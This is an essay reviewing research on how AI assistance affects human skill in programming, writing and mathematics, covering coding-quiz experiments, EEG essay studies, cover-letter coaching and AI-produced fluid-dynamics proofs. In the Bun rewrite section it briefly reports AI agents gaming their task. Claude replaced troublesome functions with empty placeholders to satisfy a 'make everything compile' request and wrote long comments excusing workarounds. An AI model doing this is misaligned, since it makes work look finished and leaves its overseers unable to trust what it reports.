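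Sheer Karny and colleagues (2024) got a more neutral result. According to Trattner, AI help improved people's performance in a fast-changing decision task while they had it, but the researchers detected no later decline in skill and no lasting benefit. Failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that there was none, but the result is a reminder that people don't automatically do worse after the help ends.

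Wu and colleagues used logic puzzles to test whether people learn less when asking for help carries a smaller penalty. The 124 participants solved puzzles alone, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. One group had no AI. The other two could ask a simulated AI to reveal where one object belonged. Each solved puzzle earned one point, and each request for help deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. Participants with the smaller penalty asked for help about twice as often, an average of 6.67 times compared with 3.33.

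All three groups improved. The group without AI gained 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, the group with expensive help 1.66 and the group with cheap help 1.32. This is the order one would expect if cheap help reduces learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference between cheap help and no help passed only a lenient statistical test, which would detect a difference up to 10% of the time when none existed. The groups were also equally accurate in the final round. The clearest difference was in speed. People who had received cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had received none.

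Wu and colleagues also looked at how long people worked on a puzzle before asking for help. Those who spent a larger share of their time working alone tended to improve more, while the number of requests made no difference once the researchers accounted for initial ability. This fits the idea that people learn from trying before they see an answer. But participants chose how long to try, and those who tried for longer may simply have been more interested in the puzzles. The session took about an hour and nobody's skill clearly declined, so at most the experiment shows slower learning.

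Surveys can cover much longer periods of ordinary work, but they depend on what people say about themselves. In a survey for Microsoft published in 2025, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. According to Margondai and colleagues, people who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking. Their reports may have been accurate, and thinking less may even have been sensible if the AI was doing the task well. An accountant who thinks less about an email because AI drafted it may still be able to write one as well as she could last year. To find out, somebody would have to ask her to write one without AI.

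## What does the evidence say about programmers?

Programmers have taken unaided tests of this kind, though mostly on things they had only just learned. The best-known experiment is in Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), which Anthropic's fellowship programme supported. The 52 participants wrote Python every week and had tried AI coding tools, but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for Python programs that do several things at once. More than half had at least seven years' experience.

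Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every second while other functions run, and a program that fetches records and handles any that are missing. They all had written instructions and web search. Shen and Tamkin also gave a random half of them a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Everyone was asked to work as fast as possible, then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

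The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The gap was about three quarters of the typical spread in scores (Cohen's d = 0.738). If AI made no difference, a gap this large would turn up only about once in a hundred such experiments (p = 0.010). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but this discrepancy barely affects the result.

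People with the assistant didn't finish significantly faster on average, although all of them completed the second task and four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. Some of those with the assistant spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for it. The finding about speed is probably out of date, because a current coding agent, which edits files and runs programs by itself, could most likely do both tasks in a few minutes.

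The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing errors. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical AI user ran into one. Fixing some of these errors meant learning how Trio works. For example, a programmer who leaves out "await" before certain functions gets a warning, because the function never ran, and has to work out why. The quiz also covered this idea.

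Nine people in the AI group retyped the assistant's code instead of pasting it. They took about as long as people without AI, but scored about the same on the quiz as the nine who pasted. The groups are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but retyping code seems to take effort without teaching much.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns.

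| What people did | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began by asking questions, then let the AI write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
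| Had the AI find errors and check their code, again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. So not everyone who used the assistant scored lower, and the overall average combines two groups with very different scores.

The two people who scored 86% began much like those who delegated everything, by having the AI write the code, but then used it to check their own understanding. The seven who asked only about concepts ran into many errors and fixed them without help, yet still tied for second fastest of the six groups with the people who gradually stopped writing code themselves. Those who handed their debugging to the AI were the slowest and learned the least.

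The table is a poor basis for advice because people chose their own pattern, and Shen and Tamkin randomised only whether they had the assistant. The two top scorers may have been unusually curious programmers who would have done well anyway, and two people are far too few to support an average. Poor understanding may have led people to keep asking the AI to fix their code, rather than the other way round. To find out whether follow-up questions help, researchers would have to tell a random half of the programmers to ask them.

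### Learning less is not forgetting

The Trio experiment is evidence of never-skilling rather than skill loss, because nobody in it could use Trio beforehand. It is useful because it shows that people with years of experience can fail to learn something new. But other researchers have cited it as if it were about decline. *Agents That Teach* (2026) describes it in a discussion of skill atrophy and says that developers who fully delegated showed the "steepest decline in skill formation". In fact, the people who handed over debugging scored lower than they did.

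The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people remembered a month later. The gap might have grown, or closed after a week of using Trio at work. Participants got a flat $150 and had no job that depended on knowing Trio, which gave them less reason to learn it. The assistant also responded only when asked. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because they leave people even less to do.

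*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with 54 computer science students rather than professionals. Each student had 50 minutes to build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses, with a five-by-five board and two moves per turn. Half had an agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the program themselves. The students didn't know they would be tested afterward.

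The agent's users built better games in less time, but they did much worse overall on questions about their own code (d > 0.80), such as which functions it contained and what a given piece of it was for. They showed no clear deficit, though, on questions about what would happen if part of the code changed. Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features, including a reset button and a new way to win, with only the limited chatbot to help. The agent group did not do clearly better than the others, although they started from better programs. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the group's poorer understanding roughly cancelled out the benefit of better code.

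As in the Trio experiment, some habits were associated with better results. Students who approved the agent's changes file by file scored 78% on the questions about their code, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by typing the next request. The students who approved file by file already knew more about web programming, and they still scored below the average for students who had written their own code.

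This is a different loss from never-skilling or atrophy. A student who can't say what a function in her game does may still be able to write such a function. The loss matters when the program breaks. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) cites interviews in which developers said that AI made work easier at first but harder once they had to debug code they hadn't written.

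### Experienced programmers

Nobody seems to have published a long study of atrophy in experienced programmers, of the kind the last section described. Margondai and colleagues say that causal evidence of deskilling in software engineering is still pending, and that the only evidence is industry data and people's own reports.

Those reports suggest that programmers are getting less practice. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. All of them used AI, and 95 answered both times. Most participants (82%) said they spent less time writing code. More of their effort went into directing the AI and judging and correcting its output, which Vella and Blincoe call "supervisory engineering work". The survey didn't test anyone's skill, and "less time" could mean an hour less a week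 or almost no coding at all.

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average they said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. The difference matters for atrophy because programmers may still get practice from work they only partly delegate. In the last section's model, if a programmer got no practice from 59% of her work, her skill would fall from 100 to about 87 in a year. If only the fully delegated fifth gave her no practice, it would fall to about 96, a drop she might never notice.

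Some of the staff thought they had noticed their skills weakening. One said, "I am for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer", but added that the skills could come back and were no longer needed. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool and could answer colleagues' questions about it from memory, but now had to ask the AI. Others reported gaining skills. Engineers who had been afraid to touch databases or user interfaces were now working on both, and one said that testing ideas faster had sped up their learning. Some occasionally solved a problem without Claude to keep in practice.

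These employees were assessing themselves for Anthropic, which sells the tool. Their answers weren't anonymous, and Anthropic acknowledges that this may have inflated the praise. It is less obvious why it would inflate complaints about atrophy, so those may deserve a little more weight. However, building an interface with Claude doesn't show that someone could build one alone. When designers admired one engineer's interface, the engineer replied that Claude had made it.

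Programmers can also be badly wrong about how AI affects them. In an experiment by METR in early 2025, experienced developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. Afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster, but their tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. If people can mistake a slowdown for a speedup on tasks they have just finished, they could easily misjudge a gradual change in their skill, in either direction.

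METR began a larger experiment that August with 57 developers, who had a median of ten years' experience. For each task they submitted, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reported that the design was failing. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed were not submitting tasks that they didn't want to do without it, and one developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. The pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off, but METR thinks the main cause was higher expectations of AI.

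Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had been in the first experiment and 4% less for those new to the study, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI were missing from the experiment.

One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. A person who always takes a taxi can usually still walk, and likewise, refusing to spend 20 hours on a job that AI can do in two isn't a sign of lost skill. But people who stop walking for years do get less fit, and it would be hard to test whether programmers' skills decline in the same way. A study would need programmers who will work without AI for months, and METR found that many wouldn't do so for a single task at $50 an hour. In an early trial of Shen and Tamkin's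 experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

### What one engineer did in 11 days

The rewrite of Bun shows in more detail which skills a programmer still uses. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code depends on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. Bun was about 535,000 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes with this kept causing leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that translating Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. He translated it in 11 days with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, which cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

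| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Deciding to translate everything at once and keep the old structure | Sumner |
| Working out how Zig patterns should look in Rust | Sumner and Claude, in about three hours of discussion |
| Writing about a million lines of code | Claude |
| Fixing about 16,000 compiler errors | Claude |
| Reviewing the changes | Other copies of Claude, with Sumner reading a lot of the code himself |
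| Noticing when the process was going wrong | Sumner |
| Deciding that the result was fit to merge | Sumner |

Sumner got a lot of practice at planning, reading code, judging results and debugging, though he was mostly debugging the agents. Two minutes into the main run, copies of Claude began disrupting one another's unsaved work, so he had Claude change the instructions to ban the commands responsible. Later, Claude treated a request to make everything compile as permission to replace troublesome functions with empty placeholders, and he changed the instructions again. His policy was to fix the process that produced bad code rather than correct the code by hand, so he got very little practice at writing Rust line by line or at tracing an individual fault to its source, which is close to the skill that suffered most in the Trio experiment.

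The rewrite fixed 128 bugs but introduced 19 known new ones, which the team has since fixed. One came from lines that look almost the same in both languages. Zig's "assert" always runs the instruction inside it, but Rust's "debug_assert!" drops that instruction from the version that users get, so a step in updating web pages silently stopped running. Spotting this takes the sort of detailed knowledge of a language that a programmer might lose after a few years of supervising agents.

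Sumner wrote the first version of Bun himself in a year, without AI, and an earlier translation by hand had taught him to do everything at once. Gergely concludes in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a project like this needs an engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely thorough set of tests. Bun's tests make more than a million checks. The rewrite is therefore good evidence that skill gained by hand was valuable for directing AI in 2026. It is much weaker evidence on whether directing AI maintains that skill, and no evidence on whether a beginner could gain it that way.

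### Clay and blueprints

Programmers disagree about whether work like Sumner's is still their craft. Lawson (2026), in *We mourn our craft*, writes as one of the last generation to code by hand. In the closing lines, which the newsletter Ramblings of a Software Craftsman reprinted, he expects to miss shaping code "like clay", chasing a bug until he fixes it at 2 AM, and being able to say "I made this". An Anthropic engineer with 25 years' experience called the change the end of an era. Another said that spending the day prompting Claude was much less fun than putting on music and writing the code.

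Les Orchard, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that there were always two kinds of programmers, "craft-lovers" and "make-it-go people". Nobody could tell them apart when they did the same work, but they make different choices now that a machine can write the code. Some people may not have known which kind they were. One of Anthropic's engineers had always believed they liked writing code, then found that "I actually just enjoy what I get out of writing code".

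But programmers can care about craft without writing every line. When Claude started adding long comments to excuse its workarounds, Sumner told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it. He was applying a craftsman's standard to code he hadn't written. In a July post, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the rewrite "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". For people who think like this, much of the craft was always in the design, and now they can spend more of the day on it. That is a fair point, but it offers little to programmers who enjoyed writing the code themselves. They have still lost something when their job becomes design, even though design is also a craft.

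Dash (2026) instead divides programmers by why they started. A smaller, more visible group took up programming as a form of creative expression, often in childhood. Most of them still write code at night and at weekends, and they can keep doing so whatever happens at work. The larger group went into programming because it was a stable, well-paid way to support a family, and they mainly stand to lose the salary.

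## What does the evidence say about writers?

Many writers believe that they find out what they think by writing it down. If they are right, someone who has AI draft a report also hands over some of the thinking that should have gone into it. Programmers can check the thinking behind a program by running it, but writers have no such test.

### Writing as thinking

In The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind*, Tim Requarth, who writes about AI tools in science, describes a scientist drafting the aims page of a grant application. The plan seemed clear in her head, but the logic keeps failing on the page, and whenever she rearranges one part, another breaks. After an hour she realises that the problem is the plan, not the wording. One theory is that people hold much of their understanding in a form they can't simply look up in memory. Writing makes them turn a vague idea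 into a definite statement, so they can check it and see what is missing.

Suppose a researcher's third experiment makes sense only if the second one succeeds, and she hasn't noticed. Writing the sentence that connects them might make her notice. An AI system working from her notes could easily write "building on these results" and hide the gap. *In which generative AI interferes with scientific training* (Occam's Typewriter, 2026) describes the same problem from the perspective of a senior scientist, who has to work twice as hard to find sloppy logic in junior researchers' polished AI drafts. The juniors also miss the corrections they would have received on their own rough drafts.

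The usual reply is that writing is only one way to let people inspect an idea. Explaining a project to a sceptical colleague is another, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed their ideas on long walks together. Planning before a draft and editing after it can also expose gaps in an idea, and perhaps arguing with an AI system can too. So people can delegate a draft without delegating the thinking, but that doesn't mean they do the thinking somewhere else. Requarth admits that he tends to move on when AI gives him a serviceable paragraph, and that he sometimes realises much later that he never worked out what he thought.

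Requarth doubts that anyone can follow the obvious advice to delegate the pointless struggle and keep the useful kind. A sentence that won't come right may mean that the writer is tired, can't find a word, or has nothing clear to say, and all three feel much the same at the time. In 2021, Harvard researchers had people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. People relied on the AI less, but they gave the most effective designs the worst ratings.

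### The MIT essay study

The best-known experiment on AI and writing is reported in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). Fifty-four people from neighbouring universities wrote essays in three groups of 18, using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Each group kept the same condition for three sessions. Eighteen people then returned for a fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote without tools and those who had written without tools used ChatGPT. The four sessions took place over four months.

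The researchers used electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) to measure how closely brain signals at different electrodes were related. These connections were strongest in people who wrote without tools and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. In the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users (83%) couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. When former ChatGPT users wrote without tools in the fourth session, some of their connections were still weaker. The researchers suggested that using AI builds up a "cognitive debt".

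The ChatGPT group's failure to quote from their essays is striking, but it is hard to remember a sentence you didn't write. People who used the search engine could quote about as well as those with no tools, so outside help alone doesn't seem to explain the failure. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in their comment on the MIT study, add that reciting one sentence is a poor test of whether someone understood the argument. Kosmyna and colleagues did ask participants about their arguments, but they didn't report the answers. The ChatGPT group's weaker sense of ownership may not tell us much either, since people who let ChatGPT write their essays could simply have been acknowledging that.

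Stanković and colleagues calculate that the study needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. In the fourth session, which matters most for judging any lasting effect, only about nine people switched in each direction. They also wrote on topics they had written about before, which could have changed both their brain activity and their essays. The study's paper also contradicts itself about which of these two groups quoted more accurately.

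The brain data can't show that ChatGPT made anyone's thinking worse. Kosmyna and colleagues counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so the count compares groups and doesn't measure how hard anyone's brain was working. By that count, the ChatGPT group had more connections than the no-tools group in the beta frequency band. Weaker connectivity might mean less effort, a different strategy or boredom. EEG is also poor at locating activity deep in the brain, including in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, according to the project's own website for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*.

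Labour-saving tools are meant to reduce effort, so less effort among the ChatGPT users would not show that they had become worse writers. To show that, the researchers would have needed to test everyone's unaided writing at the start, but the ChatGPT group used ChatGPT from the first session.

### Back to writing alone

Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues studied what happens when people go straight from writing with AI to working without it. Fortune (2025) describes four experiments in which about 3,500 participants did ordinary office tasks, such as drafting an email, writing a Facebook post or reviewing a subordinate's performance. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both alone.

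With ChatGPT, people wrote more engaging posts, longer reviews and warmer emails, according to Dataconomy's *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring* (2025). On a second task without AI, they did no better than people who had never had it, and in some cases slightly worse. They also felt more in control, but their intrinsic motivation (interest in the work and enjoyment of it) fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%.

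This feeling may be a contrast effect, much as stairs seem steeper after a week of taking the lift, and it could wear off within hours. It isn't a loss of skill, but if people feel this way every day, they have a reason to use AI for the second task too, and they would then lose the practice that maintains the skill. Participants in these experiments couldn't choose to use AI for the second task, so the results can't show how often people would.

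### Learning from a better letter

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), earlier titled *Learning not cheating*. In the first of its three experiments, 2,238 people rewrote a bad cover letter and then had a short lesson in five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making it easy to reply. One group then practised by rewriting another letter alone, a second practised with an AI tool that instantly revised the letter according to the five principles, and a third didn't practise. Everyone then had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter without AI.

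People who practised with the tool typed about a quarter as much during practice as those who practised alone, and said they made less effort, but they wrote better letters on the test. The table shows their advantage in standard deviations, and how often other people, choosing between two letters, preferred to interview the writer.

| Practice with AI compared with | Advantage on the unaided test | Advantage a day later | Preferred for interview |
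|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 0.47 | 0.46 | 54% against 47% |
| Practising alone | 0.38 | 0.41 | 54% against 50% |
| Practising alone (repeat experiment) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 51% against 47% |
| Searching Google for tips and examples | 0.46 | Not tested | 51% against 47% |
| Feedback from professional editors | 0.20 | Not tested | 51% against 51% |
| Only looking at a letter the AI had revised | No clear difference | No clear difference | 51% against 52% |

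The result in the last row explains the others. People who only read an AI-revised letter learned as much as those who could use the tool. So both groups were learning from a good example, and the researchers detected no further benefit from the effort of practice. The AI's revisions followed the five principles more closely than those of the editors, who had an average of 25 years' experience.

That comparison makes the AI look slightly better than it is. The main scores came from GPT-4o, which rated how well each letter followed the same five principles that the tool had applied. Human raters broadly agreed with GPT-4o, but when people chose whom to interview, the advantage over practising alone was only about four percentage points, and the advantage over the editors disappeared. Practising alone was also a weak basis for comparison. A day later, people who had practised alone wrote no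 better than people who hadn't practised at all, which isn't surprising because they had practised for only about four minutes.

Even with these limits, the experiments refute the idea that less effort must mean less learning. They randomly assigned thousands of people and tested them without AI, whereas the MIT study did not test people without AI in a way that could reveal a change in skill. In a survey by the same team, 62% of young American adults agreed that AI makes people learn less, which the experiments found to be false for this task.

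How much a writer can learn from an AI's example depends heavily on the task, though. The strengths of a good cover letter are easy to see. Anyone can notice that the AI has cut a long paragraph about "exceptional customer service" down to a few short points, and can do the same to the next letter. It is harder to see how someone arrived at a good argument. The reader of a finished grant application sees the plan the scientist kept, but not the two she dropped or why she dropped them. Lira and colleagues suspect for similar reasons that examples may teach less in mathematics and programming, where the final answer often doesn't show how someone reached it.

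The two groups of participants also used the AI differently. Lira's participants had just learned the principles, so they knew what to look for in the AI's version, and they were then tested on the same kind of task. Wu's participants had a task to finish but no lesson to apply, and their next task was a different one. Someone who sends an AI's email without reading it closely is in the same position as Wu's participants, even if the email would have been an excellent example to learn from.

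### A test one week later

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, come closer to testing whether writing is thinking. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Half of the students, chosen at random, could use AI. A week later, all but a few came back for a test they weren't expecting and wrote another essay on the subject, with no AI or notes.

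Students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test straight after the first essay, and 3.9 points higher a week later, when the other group averaged 50%. Their unaided second essays were also better, by 0.24 standard deviations. The 3.9-point gap is uncertain, because a gap that large would turn up about seven times in a hundred if AI made no difference. Students with AI broke the rules more often on the first test, but nobody broke them a week later. Contractor and Reyes estimate that the rule-breaking could account for about a fifth of the 7.2-point gap.

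Students in the AI group spent about 48% of their time writing, compared with 53% for the others, and used most of the difference for reading and searching. They seem to have learned at least as much, which is some evidence against the view that composing sentences is the main way to understand a subject. Most asked the AI to explain things, which is consistent with dialogue providing some of the understanding that writing does. But they still wrote a lot, so we can't conclude much from the experiment about people who don't write at all.

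The students who had AI write for them matter most here, but there were very few of them. Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of those who used AI as working with it, 27% as mixed and 9% as having it do the work, which is probably six or seven people. That last group got higher marks for their first essays, but the advantage had gone a week later. Critics of delegation would predict this pattern, but six or seven students who chose to delegate can't establish it, because they may have been the ones who cared least about blockchain.

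### People who already write well

No study seems to have followed skilled writers for months or years to find out whether AI weakens their unaided writing. Requarth doubts that a good study of scientists is possible, because hundreds of them would have to let a researcher decide for a decade which of them write their own grant applications. He still expects experts' writing skills to atrophy, partly because of evidence from aviation and medicine. The medical evidence is weaker than he suggests, since the Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no clear lasting decline in experienced doctors.

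The closest evidence comes from a trial with patent lawyers, whose work depends on exact wording. In *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the plan for the trial, Autor proposed giving lawyers a specialised AI assistant for drafting and criticising patent claims, along with training in when to use it. Contractor and Reyes report that the assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. In the customer-support study, by contrast, the newest workers gained most. Perhaps senior lawyers can tell whether the AI's wording is better, and why, while junior ones can't yet. Call-centre workers soon learn from customers whether the wording is better.

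The trial doesn't rule out that writers' skills atrophy after years of relying on an assistant. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that strong writers may suffer more than weaker ones when a workflow leaves them out of the creative stage, and that passive participation at that stage can lower satisfaction and quality.

### Sounding the same

AI can also improve each piece of writing while making the pieces more alike. Researchers usually measure similarity by using software to turn each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They calculate the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is close to 1 for very similar texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

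Several earlier experiments found that AI suggestions made people's writing more uniform, but most allowed only one kind of help, such as completing a sentence. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) let people use an AI assistant however they liked. In one experiment 200 people wrote short stories, and in another 400 wrote sales pitches for a digital camera. Half of each group had the assistant. Some participants could earn a bonus for quality and others for originality.

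More than four fifths of the people with the AI assistant asked it for at least one complete draft. The drafts were very similar, and many of the stories began with "I woke up". People then edited them and asked for changes, and the final submissions were much more varied, though on most measures still more alike than the work of people writing alone. AI users who could earn a bonus for originality copied less of the AI's text, and their camera pitches were clearly more varied than those of AI users paid for quality. Their stories differed in the same direction, but not by enough to rule out chance. The originality bonus also slightly lowered technical quality.

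Contractor and Reyes did not find that AI made their students' essays more similar. This doesn't contradict the result for stories. Their students all had the same short reading and a narrow question, and essays on the same question already had an average similarity of 0.79, so there was little variety for AI to remove. A story can begin anywhere, so more variety is lost when many begin with someone waking up.

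When stories are alike, it is mostly readers who lose out, and a writer may not notice because nobody can tell from one story that fifty others start the same way. Practice with the tools didn't seem to help. In Jo and Raghavan's experiments, people with more experience of AI relied more heavily on its suggestions, and their writing was more alike. They may have cared less about sounding different in the first place, or got used to accepting what the AI gave them.

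## What happens to mathematical skill and purpose when AI proves theorems?

Mathematics is easier to test than writing because most answers are plainly right or wrong. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher went over a mathematics topic, the pupils practised on problems, and then they took an exam without help. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbooks, others had a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4, and others had a tutor built on the same model. The tutor worked from teachers' solutions and lists of common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints rather than answers.

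During practice, pupils with the chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the pupils without AI. If a typical pupil without AI got 50 marks, one who had practised with the chatbot would get about 42. The tutor group did about as well as the pupils without AI, so the exam showed no extra learning despite their much higher practice scores.

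Many pupils asked the chatbot for the answer, and it was wrong about half the time. A current model would rarely get school mathematics wrong, so pupils would copy fewer mistakes but have less reason to work anything out. The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment shows pupils failing to learn a skill ("never-skilling") rather than losing one they already had.

### Fractions and giving up

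Adults can do worse after a few minutes with AI, even on things they learned at school. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. In the first, participants were given 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, after which the researchers removed it without warning. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". On the last three problems, people who had used the sidebar solved 57% and the others solved 74%.

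The study probably overstated that gap because of whose results it excluded. To remove people who couldn't do fractions, the researchers left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass this test by copying. The researchers excluded 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, so the AI group kept more of its weakest members.

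The second experiment fixed this by giving everyone three easy fraction problems before the assistant appeared and excluding people based on how they did. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six, which is still unlikely to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues also asked people how they had used the assistant.

| Group | People | Solved without AI | Skipped without AI | Change in share solved since the opening test |
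|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never had the assistant | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 point |
| Had it, and mainly asked for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| Had it, and asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Had it, but said they didn't use it | 37 | 89% | 7% | +11 points |

Only the people who asked for answers did worse than those who never had the assistant. But people chose how to use the assistant, so the table isn't good grounds for advising them to ask for hints. Those who ignored it solved 89% of the problems, while those who never had it solved 77%. The assistant can't have caused that difference, because the two groups had almost the same experience. The people who ignored it were probably more motivated or better at fractions, and the people who asked for answers may have been less so. Their scores on the opening test were similar, but that test was a crude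 measure because it had only three easy fraction problems.

People could also press "skip" instead of trying a problem. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping is a reasonable sign of giving up. In the first experiment, people who had lost the assistant skipped 20% of the last three problems and the others skipped 11%, but the selection flaw affects this result too. In the second, the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result was clearer in the third experiment, which used reading-comprehension questions. The 85 people who had lost the assistant skipped 8% of the questions and solved 76%, while the 83 who had never had it skipped 1% and solved 89%.

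AI probably makes some people give up sooner, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they solve fewer problems. Everyone also got the same pay however many problems they solved, so people who had become used to instant answers lost no money by skipping problems. They might persist longer in a job that depended on persistence.

People don't forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes. But those without AI had just practised on 11 problems and seen the correct solution whenever they were wrong, while many of those with the assistant had done much less work. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so they can't say whether the difference would have lasted until the next day.

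### The proof of 8 September

Unlike people practising fractions, research mathematicians work on problems that nobody has solved. Until 2026, AI was therefore fairly unlikely to solve a difficult open problem.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow that obeys them can "blow up", meaning that its velocity becomes infinite somewhere in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that blow-up can happen. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and produced a 166-page paper and 616,000 lines of Lean. At OpenAI's public prices, the computing would have cost about $6–10 million, according to NPR's *AI solved one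 of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

When Gamburd wrote, shortly after the announcement, nobody had publicly said they had read the whole paper. That still seems to be true, although several mathematicians have read parts of it. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR two weeks later that it was very hard to get any human understanding out of it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting, but said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much".

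Some of the closest published reading of the paper came from people checking whether it matches the Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that it doesn't. For example, the paper says that four extra derivatives of a function are enough to control a quantity, but the Lean proof uses five because it adds up a different series. Their point is that the Lean check proves the theorem but doesn't prove that the written argument for it is sound. They don't claim that the paper is wrong.

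They illustrate this with a simpler case. Suppose someone tries to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but wrongly factorises it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the original expression equals 1, but the product equals −1, so the argument fails. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to translate this argument into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. The statement is true, but a student who relied on the written argument would learn an incorrect factorisation.

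Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same problem with a lot of help from AI. Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, wrote on the day of OpenAI's announcement that Buckmaster had explained to him by phone the key ideas of the pair's work on related fluid equations. AI had contributed significantly to those proofs too, so using it doesn't necessarily prevent mathematicians from discussing a proof.

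### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November, Alpöge and his collaborators released three more results, which Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed from most to least "digested". The first was a readable proof of blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. The second was a proof of blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force stirring the fluid. Its general strategy was clear, but it still needed a proper write-up. The third, the Riemann hypothesis, had no written proof.

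The Navier–Stokes result was stronger than OpenAI's. Howlett had reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026) that OpenAI's proof seemed to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole.

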